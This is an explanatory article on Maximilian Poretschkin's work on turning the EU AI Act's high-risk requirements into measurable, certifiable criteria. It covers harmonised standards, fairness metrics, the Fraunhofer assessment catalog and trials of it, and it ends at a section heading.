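# Maximilian Poretschkin on conformity assessment and AI certification under the EU AI Act

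## Poretschkin's work and what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

In Maximilian Poretschkin's view, the hard part of the European Union's AI Act is translating legal principles such as fairness, transparency and traceability into technical systems. Poretschkin heads the department for AI assurance and assessments at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for artificial intelligence near Bonn. The Act is the EU's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. It obliges companies to do this translation, as Poretschkin wrote in *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2025), an article for the magazine of the German actuaries' association.

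He calls this operationalisation, which means turning a legal requirement into criteria, measurements and thresholds that someone can check. The Act requires, for instance, that training data be "sufficiently representative". Before a statistician can pass or fail a particular table of loan applicants, someone has to settle whom the table should represent and how to measure whether it does. Actuaries had done similar work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers. But Poretschkin wrote that the uncertainty was so far clearly greater with the AI Act, not least because many of its terms remain open.

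He had made the data-protection comparison a year earlier, more hopefully. Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024), a press release from the month the Act entered into force, quotes him as welcoming the new legal framework. He added that, as when the GDPR came in, people often still lacked experience in applying it to concrete cases. The press release advertised a new service to help companies comply, so the institute stood to gain if companies found the Act hard to apply. Still, lawmakers later identified similar problems. When the European Parliament and the Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they cited delays in standards and authorities.

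### Career and the 2019 white paper

Poretschkin has a doctorate in mathematical physics and has worked at Fraunhofer IAIS since 2018. According to the Lamarr Institute's undated profile, *Dr. Maximilian Poretschkin*, he heads the working group on AI testing and certification in the standardization roadmap of DIN, the German standards body. In February 2025 Fraunhofer IAIS announced that he would lead a new department. In the institute's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), he says the department's work ranges from analysing standards and legal rules to developing test criteria and automating the tests. It offers these services to companies, public authorities and the testing industry. He therefore writes about the Act as a researcher who also helps draft standards and whose department sells help with compliance.

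The idea of translating principles into checks predates the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. In 2019, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Cremers, Englander et al.) set out the groundwork for a German AI certification. Certification here means a written statement by an independent body that a system, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Poretschkin was one of thirteen authors and one of three project leads, alongside the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski of Cologne and Jan Voosholz of the University of Bonn. The project belonged to KI.NRW, an AI initiative of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

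The white paper divides the assessment of AI into six fields: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability. The fields are separated so that, as far as possible, a different kind of specialist can examine each one. The white paper aims to be more specific than the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group had published that April, which it treats as too general to certify anything against. For fairness, for example, someone must first identify the groups that the system should not disadvantage, and then quantify the chosen definition of fairness. That definition might require comparable hit rates across groups or equal treatment of equal individuals.

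The authors are more cautious about reliability. They write that translating requirements into quantitative measures and target values takes knowledge of the application as well as mathematical expertise, and is by its nature never complete. This concession matters because the document is meant to be the basis for a certification scheme, and a certificate can attest only to the properties that somebody managed to specify.

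Cremers and colleagues planned to publish an assessment catalog and certify the first applications in early 2020, leaving out some hard cases such as systems that keep learning in operation. The catalog, a guideline that lists risks, criteria and evidence for judging an AI application, did not appear until 2021.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices and allows high-risk systems if they meet strict requirements. The current wording combines the original 2024 text with the 2026 amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows both.

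Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers an AI system that is a product under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software that helps diagnose disease can fall into this group because it can count as a medical device. Since July 2026 the Act has defined a safety component more narrowly, as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A function that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

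The other way runs through the use of the system. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk, such as credit scoring. For insurers, Poretschkin points to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and possibly the software an insurer uses to recruit and develop its own staff.

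A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

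### What Articles 8 to 15 demand

Under Article 8, a high-risk system must meet the requirements in the articles that follow, taking into account its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A level of accuracy that is enough for one use may therefore be too low for another.

A bank that builds its own model for scoring loan applicants, for example, needs a risk management system under Article 9 that covers the model's whole lifecycle. The bank must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the model before use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The bank must also examine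 the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks such as manipulation of its training data.

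Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. An assessor can establish fairly quickly whether a log exists or whether the documentation is missing a chapter. It is harder to judge whether accuracy is "appropriate", because Articles 8 to 15 contain no figure for accuracy, robustness or representativeness. Article 9 requires thresholds but leaves the provider to choose them. Poretschkin's operationalisation has to fill this gap, and the bank in the example must set its thresholds before it can test anything.

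### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The lawmakers meant providers to rely heavily on technical standards to show compliance. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers data quality but not human oversight, the provider still has to prove compliance with Article 14 some other way.

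Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that chooses its own methods must show that they satisfy the Act. Where suitable standards are missing, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption of conformity. When Poretschkin wrote his article in September 2025, the European standards committee was still drafting standards, while companies had already begun to implement the Act.

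### Three routes to conformity

Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics, the provider does so itself, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. The bank checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the model match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system. No outside body has to examine the model first, and whether internal control is enough is in dispute.

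For biometric systems, the Act also provides for assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. These systems cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, so far as the Act permits them. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. If it has not, or if none exist, it must go to a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation and can run its own tests. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

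Regulated products are still assessed under their own sector's procedure. A manufacturer of medical devices follows the EU's medical device rules, and the assessment also covers the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. This avoids two procedures for one product, but a body with long experience of medical devices must now also judge training data and robustness.

When standards are missing, the provider of a biometric system must therefore bring in an outside body, whereas a bank still assesses its own credit-scoring model, but with less guidance on what would count as passing.

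A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is a problem for models that keep learning after release, one of the cases that the 2019 white paper had set aside. Under the Act, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. That may work where a provider can state limits within which the model will change, but it is harder to see how it would work where nobody can predict what the model will learn.

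### The amendments of July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for systems under the product laws listed in Annex I.

In the recitals, which introduce a law and give its reasons, the European Union's legislators cite delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. They write that these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

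The Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out. Companies can plan for a known date but have no assurance that the standards will be ready by then, because the recitals provide only that the Commission should ensure timely support.

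The legislators rewrote only one of the conformity routes in Article 43, the one for regulated products. A manufacturer does not have to bring in a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If sector law lets it assess the product itself because it has applied harmonised standards, it may still do so, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product procedure applies. Notified bodies from the product sectors may assess high-risk AI under their existing status if the authorities have already checked certain points, including their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

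Machinery no longer follows this route, because the legislators moved it to the part of Annex I where sector law governs almost exclusively. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

For other systems, a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the relevant date may keep supplying the same type and model without a conformity assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Systems for private users have no such deadline, so a credit-scoring model that a bank puts into service in November 2027 and leaves essentially unchanged may never have to pass the assessment.

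## From the Act's wording to standards and measurable criteria

Poretschkin's fullest account under his own name of how to turn the Act's wording into measurable criteria is his September 2025 article for German actuaries. He says actuaries share responsibility for this work because they choose the type of model and set the thresholds. He then discusses three questions a company has to settle before it can test anything: whether its software is AI at all, whether its data are "sufficiently representative", and how to check the data for bias. He sees similar gaps in the Act's requirements for transparency, accuracy and robustness, but does not go into them.

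### Whether a logistic regression counts as AI

The Act follows the OECD's definition of AI, which distinguishes AI systems by their ability to infer from their input how to produce an output. Poretschkin's example of a borderline case is a logistic regression that an insurer uses to predict whether a customer will become unable to work in their occupation.

A logistic regression is a fairly simple statistical model. It multiplies each piece of information about a person, such as age or type of work, by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. It then turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Software finds the weights that best fit past cases, but the formula stays the same, and an expert has often chosen which information to use.

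On one view, the insurer's model is machine learning, and the Act applies. On the other, people fixed the form of the relationship or chose the variables, so the model is a rule-based system that only does simple data processing, and the Act does not apply. Poretschkin does not say which view he prefers. If the insurer uses the model for a purpose listed in Annex III, on the first view it must meet all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and go through a conformity assessment, and on the second it has to do none of this. On the second view, the Act might also apply to one insurer but not to another with the same formula, because the first let software select the variables and the second asked an actuary.

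In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. Poretschkin writes that they did not bring the desired clarity because they were unfortunately worded. He does not say which passages he means, so it is hard to tell whether better drafting would have helped or whether the definition itself has no sharp boundary. He concludes that additional documents do not always make the Act clearer. This raises a doubt about his own four remedies, since three of them are additional documents.

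### What makes data sufficiently representative

Poretschkin finds two things unclear in this phrase from Article 10: what representativeness means, and when data is representative enough. Data can match the proportions of a population and still include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of all applicants to a bank and 1% of its records of 10,000 past applicants. The records contain only 100 members of the minority, and an error rate estimated from 100 people has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, compared with about one point for the full 10,000.

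The bank could collect extra records from the minority. Its test would become more reliable for that group, but the data would no longer match the population's proportions. The Act does not specify which of these matters more, or how large a margin of error is acceptable. Another question is which people the data should represent. A bank learns who repays only from the people it lent to, so its records show little about whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

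### Which fairness metric the bias check calls for

Computer scientists have developed many fairness metrics, most of which compare how a system treats different groups. Poretschkin writes that it is still unclear which metric, or which underlying idea of fairness, would satisfy the bias check in Article 10.

An invented example, not Poretschkin's, shows why the choice matters. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay it. The bank can predict perfectly who would repay, and it approves exactly those people.

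One common metric, equal opportunity, compares the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The decisions here meet it, because that share is 100% in both groups. The same decisions fail another metric, statistical parity, which compares approval rates among all applicants. Those rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

The bank could close the gap by approving 65 people in each group. It would then have to turn down 15 good borrowers in group A and lend to 15 people in group B who will not repay.

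| The bank's rule | Approval rate, A and B | Good borrowers approved, A and B | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 80% and 50% | 100% and 100% | 0 |
| Approve 65 people in each group | 65% and 65% | 81% and 100% | 30 |

Even with a better model, any rule that approves the same number of people in both groups would get at least 30 of the 200 applicants wrong, because the groups differ by 30 in how many would repay.

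The argument for equal opportunity is that the perfect predictor refuses nobody who would have repaid, and that a loan someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. The argument for statistical parity is that group B may repay less often because of past disadvantage, such as lower wages, and that a bank relying on accurate data carries that disadvantage forward. The choice between the metrics cannot be settled mathematically. It is not settled by the Act either, because the Act refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits and names no metric.

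National equality bodies, which deal with discrimination cases, have noticed the same problem. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), from their European network Equinet, lists ambiguous thresholds among the difficulties, along with aligning fairness measures with their legal foundations.

### Harmonised standards and the delays at JTC 21

Poretschkin's first remedy is harmonised standards, which carry the presumption of conformity. JTC 21, a committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is drafting them. Experts join it through national bodies such as DIN. According to an undated European Commission FAQ, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and accuracy. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects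 the Act and, if so, lists it in the Official Journal.

At least one standard has completed this process. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. A year earlier, the draft was still in public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

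Quality management concerns how a provider organises its work, so a bank that follows EN 18286 still has to decide for itself how to measure representativeness and which fairness metric to use. JTC 21 is working on two other documents on these subjects, one on the quality and governance of datasets and one on managing bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, describes both as still in drafting. Spain's AI supervisory authority, AESIA, also lists them as under development in its *Data and data governance guideline*, which predates the amendments of July 2026. Since EN 18286 was the first standard to be listed, neither of the two had reached the Official Journal by 19 October. No harmonised standard had therefore answered Poretschkin's questions about Article 10 more than a year after he raised them.

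JTC 21 is late mainly because its members found it hard to agree. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the committee had trouble reaching consensus on which new projects the Act required and what they should cover. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025* again reports major difficulties in reaching consensus and concludes that the committee cannot meet the Commission's deadline. The same report describes good progress on standards for digital product passports, despite controversial discussions, so the general slowness of European standard-setting does not fully explain the delay.

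JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing international standards from ISO and IEC because, as the JRC points out, these tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act instead protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A bank, for example, could manage the risk of unpaid loans very well while ignoring the risk of refusing an applicant without justification.

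The JRC writes that it may not be possible for standards to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Instead, it expects standards to contain criteria for choosing them and to require evidence that the choice is appropriate. It expects much the same for data quality metrics. Under such a standard, the bank in the loan example would still choose between equal opportunity and statistical parity, but it would have to justify its choice in writing, and an assessor could at least examine the justification. The JRC wrote this while the standards were still being drafted, so the final standard on bias could be more specific.

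### Using ISO and IEC standards in the meantime

Poretschkin's second suggestion is to use existing ISO and IEC standards. Many of them define terms that the Act leaves open, such as the representativeness or relevance of data, and JTC 21 plans to adapt some of them for Europe. For example, according to DIN's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, JTC 21 began work in July 2023 on adopting a 2021 ISO/IEC report that describes techniques for measuring bias. Poretschkin adds that insurers already know organisational standards, such as the 27000 series on information security. They have less experience with technical standards than industries that must follow safety rules, and he advises them to develop that expertise.

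He and Anna Schmitz, a colleague at Fraunhofer IAIS, had already examined how far such standards can help. In *Analyzing the baseline for harmonized standards* (Schmitz and Poretschkin, 2024), they reviewed all the international standards they considered relevant to bias and data quality. They extracted what each standard specifies about these concepts and how it recommends implementing and measuring them, and looked for advice on what to do when requirements conflict.

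Schmitz and Poretschkin found that the standards mostly measure bias by comparing groups and by looking at accuracy. In the loan example, this focus on accuracy seems to favour equal opportunity over statistical parity. The standards also put great weight on context and on the needs of the people concerned, so a company looking to them for a metric will often find advice to consider its own circumstances. They offer a wide range of methods for reducing bias, more than the Act requires. But the researchers also found inconsistencies between standards.

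The review only partly supports the advice in the article. A company can take definitions and methods from these standards, but two assessors who rely on different standards could reach different conclusions about the same data. Following an international standard also does not create a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI, but the European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore requested a new European standard.

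A document must also contain requirements to create the presumption of conformity, and the JRC notes that guidance and recommendations alone are not enough. This limits what JTC 21 can achieve by adopting international texts on bias. *Standardised bias?* points out that one of these texts, on bias in machine learning, is a technical specification rather than a standard.

### Guidance from authorities and joint case studies

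Next, Poretschkin recommends guidelines and white papers from supervisory authorities and other organisations. His reading list includes QUAIDAL (2025), a framework from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for assessing the quality of training data. Such guidance can appear sooner than a harmonised standard, but it may depend on the same unfinished work. On data quality, for example, the Spanish guideline refers readers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series and JTC 21's drafts.

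Where standards and guidance do not go far enough, Poretschkin wants lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians to study concrete uses of AI together. He considers a common language a central condition for success. He writes that computer scientists and statisticians judge the quality of an AI system with metrics, whereas lawyers prefer to describe in words what they regulate and often struggle with quantitative requirements.

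A statistician may call data biased if they deviate systematically from the population, while a lawyer is more likely to ask whether someone was treated worse because of a protected characteristic, and whether there was a justification. The two could therefore agree that a dataset is free of bias and mean different things by it. Poretschkin recommends working with examples that are as concrete as possible. In the loan example, the lawyer would have to say whether a 30-point gap in approval rates needs a justification, and the statistician would have to say how certain the bank can be that the gap is real.

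Poretschkin has taken part in at least two studies of this type, both on credit. In 2023 Genovesi, Mönig, Schmitz, Poretschkin and colleagues proposed three fairness requirements for AI systems that assess creditworthiness, as a starting point for a standard specific to that use.

The second study, by Feldkamp, Kappler, Poretschkin, Schmitz and Weiss, appeared in 2024 in a German journal for digitalisation and law. In his reading list, Poretschkin describes it as a legal and computational analysis of Article 10's fairness requirements for data. It covers how to interpret and operationalise them for credit-scoring systems. He does not report in the article which metric, if any, the five authors favoured.

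Case studies are slow, and an answer for credit scoring may not carry over to recruitment or school admissions. Poretschkin lists them last, for questions that the documents leave open. Companies may soon face such questions on fairness. The international standards that he reviewed with Schmitz leave much to context, and the JRC expects harmonised standards to leave providers a choice that they must justify. To justify its choice convincingly, a bank would need something like a joint legal and statistical study.

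### Whether technical standards can settle questions of fundamental rights

Some critics doubt that standards are the right way to answer these questions. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that harmonised standards and the CE marking come from product safety law. The EU had never before used them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with a limit, but whether a bank has violated an applicant's rights depends much more on the circumstances. Gornet and Maxwell argue that only a court can decide this. They conclude that nobody can use technical standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights, though they think standards can encourage good practice.

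They also object to who writes the standards. CEN, CENELEC and ISO are private associations, experts usually take part through employers who pay a membership fee, and industry is the largest stakeholder group at ISO. Providers or notified bodies, which are mostly private, then check systems against the standards. Private organisations therefore both draft the standards and assess the systems, while the EU institutions approve and supervise.

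This matters more because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as Gornet and Maxwell recount, and because companies find it costly to show compliance any other way. Concern about the process has continued, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

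There are some safeguards. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and the Commission reviews each standard before listing it. Authorities can also challenge the presumption of conformity by showing that a system breaks the law, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on them, and meeting it could be difficult in practice. If a standard named equal opportunity as the metric for credit scoring, an authority that objected to the 30-point gap would have to argue against a bank that had done exactly what the standard required.

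Poretschkin does not discuss this objection in his article. He presents the choice of metric as a translation problem that lawyers should help solve, and leaves open who has the authority to choose. A standard could meet the criticism by requiring the bank to measure and report both gaps, and leaving the courts to decide whether they are lawful. The bank would then know what to measure, but it could not be sure that its model had passed until a court ruled.

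## How an AI system is tested, and which tools exist

After a bank has chosen a metric and a threshold, someone has to test the model against them. Poretschkin explains why this is harder than testing ordinary software in an undated Lamarr Institute blog post, *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, written while the Act was still a draft.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

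Programmers usually build software from modules, so testers can check each unit separately and combine the results to assess the whole program. A neural network usually has no such units. Training adjusts all its parameters together, and few of them have a function that testers could check separately, so they have to test the network as a whole.

When an AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, it is hard to tell how much the tests have covered. A computer can try every set of answers to a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, because there are only 2^20, or about a million. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Researchers can prove limits on the output of some types of neural network for limited ranges of input, for example that a small change in an applicant's income never moves the score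 by more than a certain amount. Poretschkin wrote that such proofs were not yet practical for many applications.

The problem is smaller for simple models. A bank that uses logistic regression can read the model's weights one by one, and unit tests still work for the ordinary code that prepares the data.

The other difficulty Poretschkin describes is that test results can become outdated, even for simple models. Some systems keep learning in use, and others stay the same but receive data that no longer resemble their training data. Suppose a bank tests its credit scorer while interest rates are low. If rates rise, applicants with the same income and debts may default more often, and the measured error rate would no longer hold. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but nobody has modified this model, so the bank would notice the change only if it kept measuring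 the error rate. Poretschkin concludes that researchers need to develop procedures for testing AI continuously.

### Process testing and product testing

Poretschkin borrows the distinction between process testing and product testing from IT security. Process testing examines how an organisation develops and runs its AI. Product testing examines a particular application, either by checking its functions or by using a structured risk analysis to show that its developers have sufficiently reduced the major risks.

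Process testing assumes that good processes lead to good applications. A bank could document every decision, have a second team review the data, and still end up with a model that turns down good borrowers from a small group because the bank's records contain too few of them. A product test would reveal this, provided the tester compared the groups. But a product test covers one version of the model at one time, and gives little evidence of whether the bank would notice a rise in errors next year. Poretschkin adds that many AI applications cannot run without accompanying processes, which is another reason to examine those processes.

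Internal control under the Act tends towards process testing, because the bank mainly checks its own procedures and documents. Most of the measurements come from tests the bank ran during development.

### The assessment catalog, step by step

Fraunhofer IAIS published its assessment catalog in German in July 2021, as *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, and in English in January 2023, as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and eight colleagues, 2023). The English edition is written for developers to use as a guide while building a system and for assessors to use when examining one.

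The assessor starts with a profile of the application. For a credit scorer, the profile records the inputs (income, debts, payment history), the output (a probability of repayment) and the role people play, such as a loan officer who makes the final decision. It also covers legal requirements, unsuitable uses, the type of model, and whether the model keeps learning.

Next, the assessor judges how much protection the application needs in each of six dimensions, which largely match the six fields of the 2019 white paper. In his blog post, Poretschkin contrasts credit scoring, where fairness is crucial, with software that predicts when machines need maintenance. The maintenance software is unlikely to discriminate against its users, so it needs far less work on fairness.

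The assessor then works through each dimension's risk areas. Fairness has two risk areas, unfair treatment and what the catalog calls control of dynamics, which concerns risks that arise as circumstances change. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives, defines criteria, documents measures and reaches an overall judgement.

An invented example shows how this could work for unfair treatment. In the risk analysis, the bank finds that its scorer might disadvantage a small group B compared with a large group A. It sets the objective that good borrowers should have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the criterion that approval rates among good borrowers may differ by at most five percentage points. The bank has to choose both the metric and the limit itself, because the catalog is a guide to setting criteria for a specific application.

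The catalog groups measures under four headings:

- **Data:** the bank could collect more records from group B.
- **AI component:** it could retrain the model so that errors on group B count for more.
- **Embedding** (the software and people around the model): a loan officer could review every narrow refusal.
- **Operation:** the bank could recalculate the gap every month.

For the overall judgement, suppose the test data contain 900 good borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, and the scorer approves 810 from A and 86 from B. The approval rates are 90% and 86%, so the gap of four points meets the criterion. But group B is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the bank cannot rule out a gap twice as large as it meant to allow. A careful assessor would ask for more records, or for a criterion that takes the margin of error into account.

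After judging the risk areas, the assessor summarises each dimension and then weighs the dimensions against one another, because they can conflict. For example, the bank cannot measure its gap without knowing who belongs to group B, but data protection may discourage it from collecting that information.

The 2021 and 2023 editions predate the final Act. A new edition came out in December 2026, according to the press release *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2026). It draws on trials in companies and explains in detail how the catalog's criteria relate to the Act's requirements. That should save companies some work, but the catalog is still not a harmonised standard, so a system that meets its criteria gains no presumption of conformity.

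### An outside trial on emotion recognition

Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) has called the catalog a gold standard. Some evidence from outside the institute comes from *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in which the Graz researchers Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalog to software that recognises emotions in faces. An art installation had used the software to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. In an earlier attempt, the researchers could only list the software's faults, because nobody was developing it any more. This time they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

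The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions and got 54% right. In further tests, its average confidence was only about 27%, when giving all four emotions equal probability would produce 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39. The training data contained no information on age, gender or race, so the researchers could not check fairness. They used other software to estimate these attributes, added a third set of images and built a larger network.

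| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the difference between them does not measure the improvement exactly. The rise in confidence is also less clearly good than Autischer and colleagues suggest. If they measured confidence and accuracy on the same images, the improved model's average confidence is 79% but its accuracy is only 68%. A tester who required confidence to match accuracy might have failed the model.

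On fairness, the improved model was right for 70% of women and 66% of men. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points, which the researchers considered acceptable, and the model was least accurate on African-American faces. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers could not find more images of older people and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They judged that the system met the fairness criteria, but wrote that the age gap would have to be resolved before the system was used elsewhere.

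The same people built the system, decided which gaps were acceptable and passed it. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would add validation. They also examined only reliability and fairness, for lack of time.

The study is better evidence for the catalog as a development tool. Working through the criteria led the researchers to look for demographic data they had lacked and to test more than accuracy. They conclude that the catalog can prepare a company for a conformity assessment but cannot replace one. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses for which a provider may need a notified body.

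### Collecting evidence during development

The Graz researchers had to add much of the missing evidence afterwards. The white paper *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers produce such evidence as they work. Poretschkin is one of its eight authors, seven of whom work at Fraunhofer IAIS. The paper adds documents and checks to the phases of MLOps, an established way of organising how a team develops, releases and monitors machine-learning models.

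One of these documents is the decision record, a form with ten fields that include the people involved, the context, the decision, the arguments and links to related records. In the white paper's invented example, a team at the design stage asks whether its system uses personal data and could disadvantage groups of people. The team rates the risk as medium and decides to examine the training data, the training process and the model's outputs for bias. Three later records depend on this decision, and an auditor could follow them to check whether the team carried it out.

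A datasheet describes the data and builds on a list of more than 50 questions that Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. The questions include why someone created a dataset, what errors it contains and how it breaks down by age or gender. If the Graz researchers had received a full datasheet, they would have seen at once that the demographic information was missing.

The metric catalog helps a team translate a goal such as "the system is fair" into numbers it can measure before release and, in many cases, afterwards. Continued measurement addresses Poretschkin's concern about test results that lapse. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers repay, but it can check immediately whether its applicants have changed. For numerical data, Fink and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of the applicants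 in the training data earned less than €2,500 a month, 55% of this month's applicants do, and the difference is smaller at every other income. The test statistic is then 0.15, and the bank can set a threshold that triggers an alarm.

Such a test can give a false sense of security. If people start to default more often while their incomes stay the same, the distribution of incomes does not change and the test raises no alarm. The bank would still need repayment data to notice the rise in defaults.

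#### The trial at BITMARCK

BITMARCK, an IT company whose customers include more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers, has tried the method. Sermad Abbas, a data scientist there, wrote the white paper's chapter about it. The company divides its AI projects into six phases, from first idea to production, and has assigned decision records to each. Before a project moves on, the team must meet the requirements on a checklist covering the project's documents and the measured quality of the system. BITMARCK also replaced most of the datasheet's open questions with checkboxes and tables so that its data protection and security officers could find what they needed.

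One team began using the method in the first phase of its project, with close support from the people who wrote the guide, and other teams followed. Lisa Prepens, a data scientist, recalls that the decision records were an enormous amount of work at first, and that it was not always clear how a question related to the project. The next phase was easier because her team knew the procedure and could build on its earlier answers.

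Abbas warns teams not to leave the records until just before the end of a phase. By then, changing the system may be so expensive that teams use the records only to justify what they have already done. An auditor who sees a complete set of records may find it hard to tell whether they guided the project or were written afterwards.

The chapter contains users' impressions and practical advice, but no figures on hours spent or faults found, and no comparison with projects that didn't use the method. It makes a good case that a large company can fit these documents into its normal work. This evidence does not fully support the white paper's conclusion that the method has already established itself as effective.

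#### Whether the catalog is too cumbersome

The catalog was criticized in 2023 as cumbersome because of its size. It has more than 200 criteria, and the Graz researchers ran out of time after two of the six dimensions. BITMARCK's approach partly addresses this by spreading the questions over the phases of a project and letting teams refer back to earlier answers. Fink and colleagues also propose that companies settle recurring questions once, with standard procedures, so that individual teams no longer need to document them.

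That helps a company with many AI projects more than a company with a single product, because the latter has nobody to share the work with. Prepens's experience suggests that the burden is greatest at the start, when a small company is most likely to give up. The new edition's links to the Act may save some duplicate work, but they do not by themselves reduce the number of questions.

### The tools of ZERTIFIZIERTE KI

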